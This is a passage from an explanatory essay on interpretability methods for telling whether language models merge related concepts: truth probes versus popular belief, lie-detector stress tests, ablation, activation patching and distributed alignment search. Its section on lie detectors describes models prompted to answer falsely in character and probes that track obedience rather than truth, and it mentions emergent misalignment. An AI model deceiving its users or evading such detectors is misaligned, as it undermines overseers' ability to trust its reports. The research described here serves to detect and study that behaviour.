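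This code has a weakness that doesn't show up in the four statements. If the network represents an object by adding the patterns for its properties, it can't distinguish a small, heavy cube from a large, light one. The first gives (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0), and the second also gives (0, 0). Adding a third neuron with the value ½ for "large" and "light" and −½ for "small" and "heavy" separates the cubes by 2 on that neuron, while the first neuron still provides the shared scale. Bernardi and colleagues found that arrangements like this, in which the conditions form a slightly distorted square or box, can keep transfer high while allowing a linear probe to learn every grouping. Probes for two concepts therefore need testing on the combinations in which the concepts conflict.

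### Truth and popular belief

People who want to find out what an AI system knows have a particular reason to separate truth from popular belief, because a probe that detects whether people would believe a statement can look almost as good as one that detects whether the system takes it to be true.

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 statements as true or false, and they divide like this.

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
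|---|---|---|
| **True** | 490 | 10 |
| **False** | 10 | 490 |

A perfect probe for popular belief gets 980 of these right, so it scores 98% as a truth probe. It also scores about 98% on new statements from the same sources, because they have the same mixture. A probe that reads truth but makes random errors on 3% of statements scores 97%, so it ranks lower on the usual test.

Only the 20 statements in the other two cells can distinguish the two probes. They might include "people use only 10% of their brains", which is false but widely believed, and "the banana is a berry", which is true in botany but surprises most people. On these 20, the popular-belief probe gets none right and the truth probe gets about 19. If the researcher instead collects 250 statements for each cell, the popular-belief probe's accuracy drops to 50% overall. The researcher can then also train one probe for truth and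 another for popular belief on the same statements, and check that neither predicts the other's labels.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came close to this design, using beliefs from the past. For each of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements that the character would have rejected. A probe could tell the two kinds apart 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to that of a truth probe trained on ordinary facts (cosine −0.003).

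Perpendicular weights don't guarantee that two probes give independent scores. A probe that reads only the first neuron is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, but if those neurons' activations have a correlation of 0.96, so do the probes' scores. Truth and popular belief have this correlation in the table above. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a version of the cosine that accounts for how activations vary predicted almost perfectly how well truth probes transfer between subjects (R² = 0.98).

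The truth probe's average scores are therefore better evidence than the cosine. True statements that the characters would have accepted scored +0.41. Falsehoods they would have believed scored −1.10, and falsehoods they would have rejected scored −0.97. The believed falsehoods thus scored slightly lower than the rejected ones, when they would have scored much higher if the probe had been tracking what the characters would have believed.

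It is less clear how far this result extends to popular belief in general. Claude, another language model, wrote the statements under instructions to use superseded theories in one group and to include made-up historical events in the other, so the 95.2% may partly reflect a difference between kinds of claim. More importantly, a modern model's training text about the aether mostly describes it as nonexistent. Past belief is therefore already distinguishable from truth in the training text, which is mostly not the case for present-day belief.

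Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the truth probe follows a character's beliefs while the model plays that character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, after which it identified itself as the character 98% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the scores of falsehoods the character believes rose by only 0.05. Scores rose more in models with emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow such as bad medical advice leads to harmful behaviour in general. In those models, statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

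Playing a character did have some effect, however. When the researchers simply told the model to be the character, the truth probe's scores fell for every kind of statement. They fell by an average of 1.61 for truths known in the character's time but by only 0.91 for falsehoods the character believed, which narrowed the gap between the two by 0.70. The model still separated truth from the character's beliefs, though less cleanly.

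### Negated and unknown statements

Popular belief is one of several properties that a probe could detect instead of truth. Another is how closely the things named in a statement are associated. "Paris is in France" is true and names two places that often appear together, while "Paris is in Japan" is false and names two that seldom do. Negation separates truth from association because "Paris is not in France" is false, even though the two names are as closely associated as before.

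Bao and colleagues trained truth probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

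They conclude that the weaker models don't represent truth consistently, and that earlier researchers were wrong to blame the probes. The trend supports them, since the same kinds of probe worked on the stronger models. But the probes' training data contained no negated statements, so nothing in it favoured truth over association. The weaker models might also have a direction for truth that the probes missed. Ying and colleagues found something similar across subjects. Probes trained on one subject often did poorly on another, but a single probe trained on all of them did well. They propose that models have some directions for truth in general and others for truth in particular subjects.

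Other studies have also found several directions for truth, where earlier researchers hoped to find one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that these directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning, and that they change with the instructions in the prompt. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions for a correct answer in different tasks were nearly perpendicular. A truth probe may therefore fail on a new task because it uses the wrong direction for that task, so its failure doesn't show that the model has merged truth with falsehood there.

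A probe can also merge categories that the model keeps separate. Most truth probes have only two answers, so they must treat everything that isn't true as false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model should have no grounds to accept or reject. They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Ordinary probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even though they could abstain.

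Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained three separate probes to distinguish true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, each from all the others. Combined, these distinguished the three classes much better. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one scale, the directions of the first two probes should have been opposite and spanned only one effective dimension. They spanned 1.93, so "false" appears to be more than the absence of "true" in these models. The third class is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned to recognise odd, unfamiliar names such as "Staakess" rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for real gaps.

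### Lie detectors under stress

The clearest evidence that a probe can track the wrong thing comes from lie detectors, which are probes trained to recognise when a model says something it takes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three models questions while the models played characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. It paired these answers with the models' ordinary answers to the same questions, for 8,916 responses in total. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

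In the easy version of the test, each answer comes after the instruction that produced it. A probe could then succeed by detecting the instruction to play a flat-earther, without using any information about the answer. In the hard version, the true and false answers both come after that same instruction, so only the answers differ.

In each of three further tests, truth conflicts with one other property. In the first, examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. In the second, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not instructed to express it. In the third, the model must put its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and only the wrong answer follows the rule.

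The researchers tested eight earlier detectors and an adapted version of one of them. Here are the AUROCs for four of these and for a new probe, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Easy version | Hard version | Against likelihood | Against the character's belief | Against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, placed in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
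| Role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus questions that the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

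All four older probes did well in the easy version, but in the last test they tended to rank false answers above true ones. The fourth probe's AUROC of 0.032 means it did this in about 97% of comparisons. In its training data, honest answers were probably also the ones that did what the model was supposed to do, so the probe learned to detect obedience and truth together.

The new probe shows that Llama itself does not merge truth with obedience, at least in these tests. It is linear, like the older probes, and separates the two perfectly in the same model. The older probes merged them because their training data merged them. The new probe's perfect score against obedience is unsurprising, since its training included questions for which obeying meant answering falsely. Its score of 0.976 in the hard version is more impressive, because its training included none of the characters.

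Even so, von Klinski and colleagues don't present the new probe as a finished lie detector. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests against single properties, yet scored 0.171 in the hard version with the characters. Something other than likelihood, the character's belief or obedience must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified what. The new probe could have a similar weakness that none of these tests would expose.

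### When no human knows the answer

All the tests so far depend on someone knowing which statements are true. A researcher can separate truth from popular belief because experts know that people use more than 10% of their brains. Separating truth from what the best-informed human would believe is harder, because the two agree on every statement that people can label correctly. None of the 1,000 statements in the table would distinguish them, and a probe for expert opinion would score 100%. No set of correctly labelled statements, however large, can show which of the two a probe reads. They could differ when an AI system knows things no human does, and this is the central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge.

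Researchers can test for separate readouts in models trained to make known errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears. The researchers trained probes on Alice's answers to easy questions and applied them to hard questions in Bob's prompts. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the probes' outputs matched the correct answers to a significant extent. This is encouraging because their training included no hard questions and none of Bob's prompts. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions and had designed the training that produced Bob's errors. A model may represent human errors quite differently after training on billions of documents that discuss them.

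*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested probes on false facts that researchers had implanted in a model through further training. Probes trained on ordinary statements tended to rate the implanted falsehoods as true in multiple-choice questions. The probes may be tracking what the model accepts rather than what people believe, since nobody outside the experiment believes the implanted facts. But if the training documents present a false fact as common knowledge, the model also learns that people believe it, and a probe for human belief would give the same result. Stating the false facts in the prompt had a similar effect on the probes, which makes it even harder to tell what they were detecting.

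Researchers could also record a probe's outputs on open questions and wait for someone to settle them. Cases where most experts turned out to be wrong would then distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what experts believed at the time. This test covers only questions that people eventually answer, and it is informative only if the model already represented the correct answer as true when the researchers recorded the output. If it didn't, even a perfect probe for what the model represents as true could get the question wrong.

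## Testing whether the model uses the distinction

A probe can show that a layer's activity differs between two concepts, but not that the difference affects what the model does. To test that, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the activity and see what happens to the output. This assumes that one item among many in shared storage can cause an output, which three philosophers denied before most of today's methods existed.

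### Sixteen propositions in one network

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts with how people ordinarily explain each other's thinking. In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used.

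The philosophers then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen propositions were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs stood for the animal and eight for the rest of the sentence, so "Dogs have fur" was encoded as 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has only 73 adjustable numbers, and many of them contribute to every answer.

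Network B was trained on the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In older models of memory, each proposition has its own place in a diagram, and adding one doesn't change the others. Networks A and B differed in many weights, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition, rather than another, caused an output. They argued that if human memory works the same way, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston (the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off) doesn't exist. They took no position on whether human memory works this way.

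Network A classifies "Dogs have fleas" as true and "Fish have fleas" as false, so it distinguishes the two propositions even though both depend on the same few units. But if the argument is right, nobody can test whether a network uses two concepts separately by finding out which one produced an answer.

Critics suggested looking at the hidden units' activity instead of the weights, since each proposition produces its own pattern there. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a pattern of activity lasts only as long as its input, while a belief lasts even when nobody is using it. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, for example. That reply is reasonable for beliefs, but not for the concepts a network uses on the input it is processing, which exist only as activity. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered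 a hidden code that stored each proposition separately, though they thought it was up to their critics to find one.

### Clark's test and Stich's objection

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that we don't need to find a belief's location to know what it causes. As Stich describes the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. You would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but you would have called even without believing that cats have fur.

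Networks A and B allow a crude version of this test. Network A is roughly what Network B would have been without the proposition "Fish have eggs". Both classify "Dogs have fur" as true, so by Clark's test the proposition about fish did not cause Network B's answer about dogs. We can conclude this even though nobody can say which weights hold the proposition about fish.

Stich objected that the test fails when a second belief would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reasons only from his belief about the train. That belief caused his conclusion, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing. Stich thought such cases were common, because people often have several beliefs that could each lead them to the same conclusion.

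The objection applies only when removing a belief leaves the conclusion unchanged, since the belief may still have been the cause. If removing it changes the conclusion, the belief made a difference, whatever else was available.

### Removing a part

Ablation is Clark's test applied to a network. A researcher

1. chooses a part, such as a neuron or a direction in a layer's activity;
2. records the model's output on a set of inputs;
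3. runs the same inputs again while holding that part at a constant value, usually zero or its average;
4. compares the two sets of outputs.

To remove a direction v of length 1 from the activity h, the researcher subtracts whatever lies along it:

new h = h − (v · h) v.

If v is (0.8, 0.6) and h is (5, 0), the strength along v is 4. Subtracting 4v from h gives the new activity (1.8, −2.4), whose strength along v is zero. The strength of any feature whose direction is perpendicular to v does not change.

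Stich's problem returns when another part of the model can perform the same function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), interventions systematically miss causes in such cases.

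The same paper also describes the problem that causes don't always form chains. Suppose changing one neuron raises a second from 3 to 4, and the output depends only on whether the second is above 2. The first neuron affects the second and the second affects the output, but this change to the first doesn't affect the output.

Compensation can occur without a backup taking over. GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads, the units that bring information from other positions, copy the name "Mary" forward, while others suppress it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that this opposition already exists in the intact model. On this task, all seven heads that followed the paper's law relating intervention size to effect opposed other heads in this way.

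Suppose, as an invented example, that the copying heads add 5 to the score for "Mary" and the opposing heads always subtract 40% of what the copying heads add, for a total of 3. Removing the copying heads reduces both contributions to zero, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. Other heads seem to have compensated for part of the loss, although no backup heads have become active. Earlier work on the same task also found backup heads that copy the name when the main ones are missing, so real compensation can happen too.

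An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores a concept, because other parts of the model may compensate for the one removed. Removing several parts together can help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A set of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Swapping activity between inputs

Ablation can show that a part of the model matters without showing what information it carries. To test that, researchers copy the part's activity from one input to another, which they call activation patching or an interchange intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activity of one part, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that part's activity with the saved activity. If the model now completes the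 second prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably carries information that the model uses to locate landmarks.

A swap predicts a particular new answer, whereas an ablation predicts only that something will get worse. This makes it harder for a swap to succeed by accident. But a whole layer may carry everything the model knows about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is made of iron. To test whether the model uses location separately from material, the researcher swaps a single direction:

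new h = h(Colosseum) + (v · h(Eiffel Tower) − v · h(Colosseum)) v.

The Colosseum's activity now has the Eiffel Tower's value along v and keeps its own values in every perpendicular direction. If v encodes only location, the model's output should place the Colosseum in Paris but still describe it as made of stone.

### Distributed alignment search

The swap depends on finding the right direction, and a probe's direction is often not the best one for changing the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns directions from the effects of swaps.

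1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with named intermediate steps such as A and B.
2. The researcher chooses a layer and assigns a number of dimensions to each step. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, any remaining dimensions hold activity that is irrelevant to the algorithm.
3. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm gives the answer that would be correct if the first input kept everything except A, and took A from the second.
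4. The computer rotates the network's activity for both inputs, swaps the dimensions assigned to A, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
5. Training adjusts the rotation, but never the network, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a perfect score for every step means all the swaps have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

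Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that reports whether two statements are both true. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, its two neurons and its output are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

and a positive output means "both true". Suppose the first input has only the second statement true, and the other input has both true. Taking the first statement from the other input should turn the answer from "no" to "yes".

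| Activity | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second statement true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | No |
| Both statements true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |
| First input with h₁ swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | No |
| First input with the rotated direction swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |

Swapping one neuron fails because each neuron mixes the two statements. Rotating the activity back by 20 degrees separates them. The two inputs become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and swapping the first coordinate then works. A researcher who looked only at single neurons would find complete sharing and no way to change one statement alone, even though the network uses the two separately. Ramsey and colleagues said that this kind of hidden separate code would undermine their argument, although they were mainly concerned with the network's weights and this code is in its activity.

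The method also works on language. Geiger and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence makes another true. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses this pattern, since people who aren't playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The researchers looked for two separate variables: whether the sentences contained a negation, and whether one word implied the other. They assigned each variable 256 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's ninth layer, and every swap had the predicted effect on the examples used to fit the rotation.

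A second search showed that the variable for implication split almost perfectly (98%) into the identities of the two words. At that layer, BERT seems to have represented "taxi" and "car" separately rather than the fact that one implies the other. In a different network, which judged whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way, the variable for "these two are equal" could not be split into the identities of the objects. A variable that behaves as one unit in a swap may therefore contain several things that the network could use separately, which only a finer search will reveal.

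### Comparing four effects

To test for conflation, a researcher needs to change each of the two concepts and measure the answers that depend on each. For example, a country's capital and its largest city are the same in France but different in Australia (Canberra and Sydney) and Turkey (Ankara and Istanbul). A researcher who has found a candidate direction for each concept can copy the value along one direction at a time from Turkey to Australia. If the model uses the concepts separately, copying the capital value should make it say that Australia's capital is Ankara but its largest city is still Sydney.

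The numbers below are invented. Each is the share of answers, across many pairs of countries, that switch to a city in the other country.

| Pattern | Direction swapped | Capital answers that switch | Largest-city answers that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate use | Capital | 80% | 5% |
| | Largest city | 4% | 78% |
| A common part | Capital | 80% | 45% |
| | Largest city | 40% | 75% |
| Possible conflation | Capital | 80% | 78% |
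| | Largest city | 79% | 80% |

In the first pattern, swapping a direction mainly changes its own kind of answer. In the second, each direction also carries information that both kinds of answer depend on, such as which country the question is about, but the model still uses part of the difference between the directions. In the third, swapping either direction has almost the same effect.

The results suggest conflation if the two rows have the same proportions, even if the four numbers aren't equal. For example, if each swap changed 80% of the capital answers and 40% of the largest-city answers, the largest-city answers would just be harder to change. A rough check is to multiply the numbers along each diagonal and compare the products. For separate use, 80 × 78 is 6,240 and 5 × 4 is 20. For possible conflation, the products are 6,400 and 6,162, which are about as close as we would expect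 if both swaps changed the same thing. The check is rough because percentages can't rise above 100 or fall below zero.

The third pattern may not be conflation, because the researcher may have chosen the directions badly. If both directions mostly carry the identity of the country, swapping either one will change every answer, even in a model that distinguishes capitals from largest cities. The researcher has to search for a pair of directions that separates the concepts, for instance by using distributed alignment search with an algorithm that treats them as two variables. As with the children who merged weight with density, one experiment can't establish conflation, because conflation requires that the concepts are never distinguished. But one successful separation can refute it for the cases tested.

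If all four numbers are near zero, the model may have compensated, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer. Swapping random directions gives a useful baseline, because disturbing any part of a model can change its predictions, as random ablations did in the word-sense experiment on GPT-2.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025, Anthropic ran this kind of test with three variables instead of two. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They split the model's activity into features using a method related to sparse autoencoders, grouped the features by their apparent role, and then replaced one group at a time.

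| What the researchers replaced | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" with "synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" with "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt with another | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

Each change altered one part of the answer and left the other two alone, which is the pattern we would expect if the model uses the parts separately. The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. So the model shares one concept of smallness across languages and keeps track of the language separately, which is why the sharing doesn't lead it to answer a French question in Chinese.

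The sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The features for "large" also often had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise found shared internal circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. In that study, altering a small set of features in the final layers could change the language of the answer.

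The features for "opposite" and "synonym" are an example of misleading overlap. They have contrary effects on the answer, yet every pair of directions the method used to detect them had a positive inner product. A researcher who measured only these directions would have correctly found that the concepts were related, but not that the model uses them in contrary ways.

The experiment's main weakness is how strongly the researchers changed the features. To turn opposites into synonyms, they set the synonym features to six times their activity in an ordinary prompt about synonyms, and the answer changed only at about four times that activity. The model would probably never be in such a state while reading normal text. The result is still convincing because the answers changed in such specific ways in all three languages, but changes this strong can produce an effect through a mechanism that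 the model doesn't normally use.

### Routes that are normally inactive

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen even with a swap of ordinary strength. Their smallest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden neurons, whose activations are x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is connected to the output, but its activation is always zero.

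Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher swaps in activity from an input of 5. Swapping the third neuron changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Swapping a direction halfway between the first and second neurons instead adds 2, half the difference between the inputs on the first neuron, to each of those neurons. The activity becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This swap succeeds even though its direction doesn't include the third neuron, the only one the network normally uses.

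They found something similar in GPT-2 Small with the sentences about Mary and John. The model uses the order of the names to decide which one to repeat. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this order, first in the neurons of a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and then in the running total that each layer adds to. Later parts of the model don't read part of the direction they found, so they also tried the swaps without that part. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

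| Activity swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction among the neurons had a large effect, but swapping all of them did not shift the output as intended, which is a warning sign. The layer may hold two records of the order of names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every such layer between two parts of a model that communicate. The layer's 3,072 neurons also feed into only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect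 on what follows, which leaves plenty of room for misleading directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they point out that the suspicious direction changed only about 4% of the answers. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since their own searches in other models reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the fall in preference is a better measure, because several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer, and three parts with effects of this size would be enough to change it.

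Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model output "Paris", and it would probably fail with any other landmark. This is a strong objection to the claim that the model stores locations in that direction. But it also supports the warning, because a researcher who tested only the original pair would have seen a nearly perfect result.

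They also argue that the check for unread parts can reject a correct direction. In the three-neuron network, removing the unread part of the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this shortened direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the misleading direction does better on the check. If we first stretch each shortened direction back to length 1, both swaps give 5. Either way, this network is too small for the check to identify the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the division of roles in their small example is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal.

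Whether to call these cases illusions matters less for conflation than the possibility, common to all of them, that the swap opened a route that is otherwise inactive. Suppose a swap changes a model's answers about capitals but not its answers about largest cities. This shows that someone can make the model answer the two kinds of question separately, but the model may not do so in normal use. The researcher should check that swapping the whole layer has a similar effect and that the changed activity resembles what real inputs produce.

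The same problem affects edits to what a model knows. Researchers can sometimes change a fact that a model recalls by altering weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by creating a new pathway rather than by changing the stored fact.

### Alignments that can fit any algorithm

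Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, so it can miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. Allowing any reversible transformation would remove this limit, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task.

Two of the proof's assumptions explain most of the result. First, different inputs produce different activity in every layer. Second, for every possible answer, some activity makes the later layers produce that answer. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then determine the exact input from the activity, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and supply activity that produces that output. The transformation therefore performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

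The assumption that each input produces different activity rules out the clearest cases of conflation, in which two inputs produce identical activity throughout a layer. In all other cases, an unrestricted transformation could map two concepts to separate variables even if the network doesn't use the difference between them.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the ones about Mary and John, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, swaps gave the predicted answers almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

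One reply is that such an alignment is a form of memorisation, which a suitable test can expose. When the researchers fitted the transformation on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Ordinary test sentences had not revealed the problem because they recombined the same names. Testing on new names is the same precaution as testing a probe on sentences that avoid the words it was trained on.

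Another reply is to allow only linear transformations, as Geiger and colleagues did. In the largest Pythia model the researchers tested, linear alignments improved during training roughly as the model did, and became almost perfect only at the end. But linear alignments aren't entirely reliable either. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and Geiger and colleagues had already found that their method could control random networks to some extent if the hidden layers were much larger than the input.

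Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a principled way to decide how complicated a transformation should be. They recommend using a linear one when there is reason to believe the network stores the concepts linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. If a linear search fails to separate two concepts, that is weak evidence of conflation, because the network may store them nonlinearly. A linear search provides much better evidence that the model uses the two separately if it succeeds on new words and fails on a copy of the network with random weights.

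## Testing cases where the two concepts call for different answers

Interventions require access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders. Without that access, researchers can still test a model by asking questions whose right answer depends on which of two concepts applies, much as Smith and colleagues tested children with cubes that were small but heavy.

To build diagnostic cases for concepts A and B, a researcher works out which answer each concept implies for a range of inputs and keeps only the inputs where the answers differ. Everything else should stay the same, including the wording, the length and the order of the options. The researcher also needs a matched set of inputs for which A and B imply the same answer. Suppose a model gets 30% of the diagnostic cases wrong. If it gets 28% of the matched set wrong, the task is hard for it even without a conflict.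 If it gets only 2% of the matched set wrong, the conflict between A and B probably causes most of its errors on the diagnostic cases.

### Numbers and strings of digits

The number 331 is closer in value to 357 than to 231, but as a string of characters it is closer to 231, which differs from it by only one digit. A language model needs to read digits both ways because it processes prices as well as telephone numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models distinguish between the two readings.

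They first asked each model to rate how similar two numbers are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each of these numbers is a single token in all six models, so differences in how the models split up digits can't explain the results. The researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The numerical distance is

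d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. For positive numbers this is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance is 0.07 between 331 and 357, and 0.30 between 331 and 231.

After turning both distances into similarities, they fitted the ratings with the formula

rating ≈ α + β × (string similarity) + γ × (numerical similarity).

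They did this for plain numbers and for numbers inside int() or str(), which in code mark a value as a whole number or as text. The table gives the average R² across the six models, where R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula explains.

| Number in the prompt | Both similarities | Numerical only | String only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int(331) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
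| str(331) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The last column overstates how string-like the models are. Numbers that share their first digits also tend to be close in value, so edit distance would partly predict a model's ratings even if they depended only on value. A fairer measure is how much string similarity adds to a formula that already includes numerical similarity. It adds 0.12 for plain numbers, less than 0.08 with int() and 0.21 with str(). The labels therefore shift the ratings in the right direction, which they could not do reliably if the model had a single merged concept of "digits". But int() doesn't entirely remove the influence of the string.

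These ratings are answers to a vague question, not measurements of internal activity. Someone who says that 331 and 231 look alike hasn't made a mistake. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also gave the models a practical task with a right answer. For example, a model that needs a chemical at 785 parts per million must choose between test tubes at 685 and 791.

Each three-digit case starts with a target made of three random digits from 2 to 9. The string-like option is the target with its first digit lowered by 1. The numerical option keeps the target's first digit and replaces the other two with digits that appear in neither the target nor the string-like option. The string-like option is always exactly 100 away from the target, while the numerical option is never more than 88 away. The five-digit cases follow the same method. For example, a target of 25337 has the options 15337 and 26886.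 All six models made some errors. These are the rates for three of them, averaged over both orders of the options.

| Model | Wrong tube, three digits | Wrong tube, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

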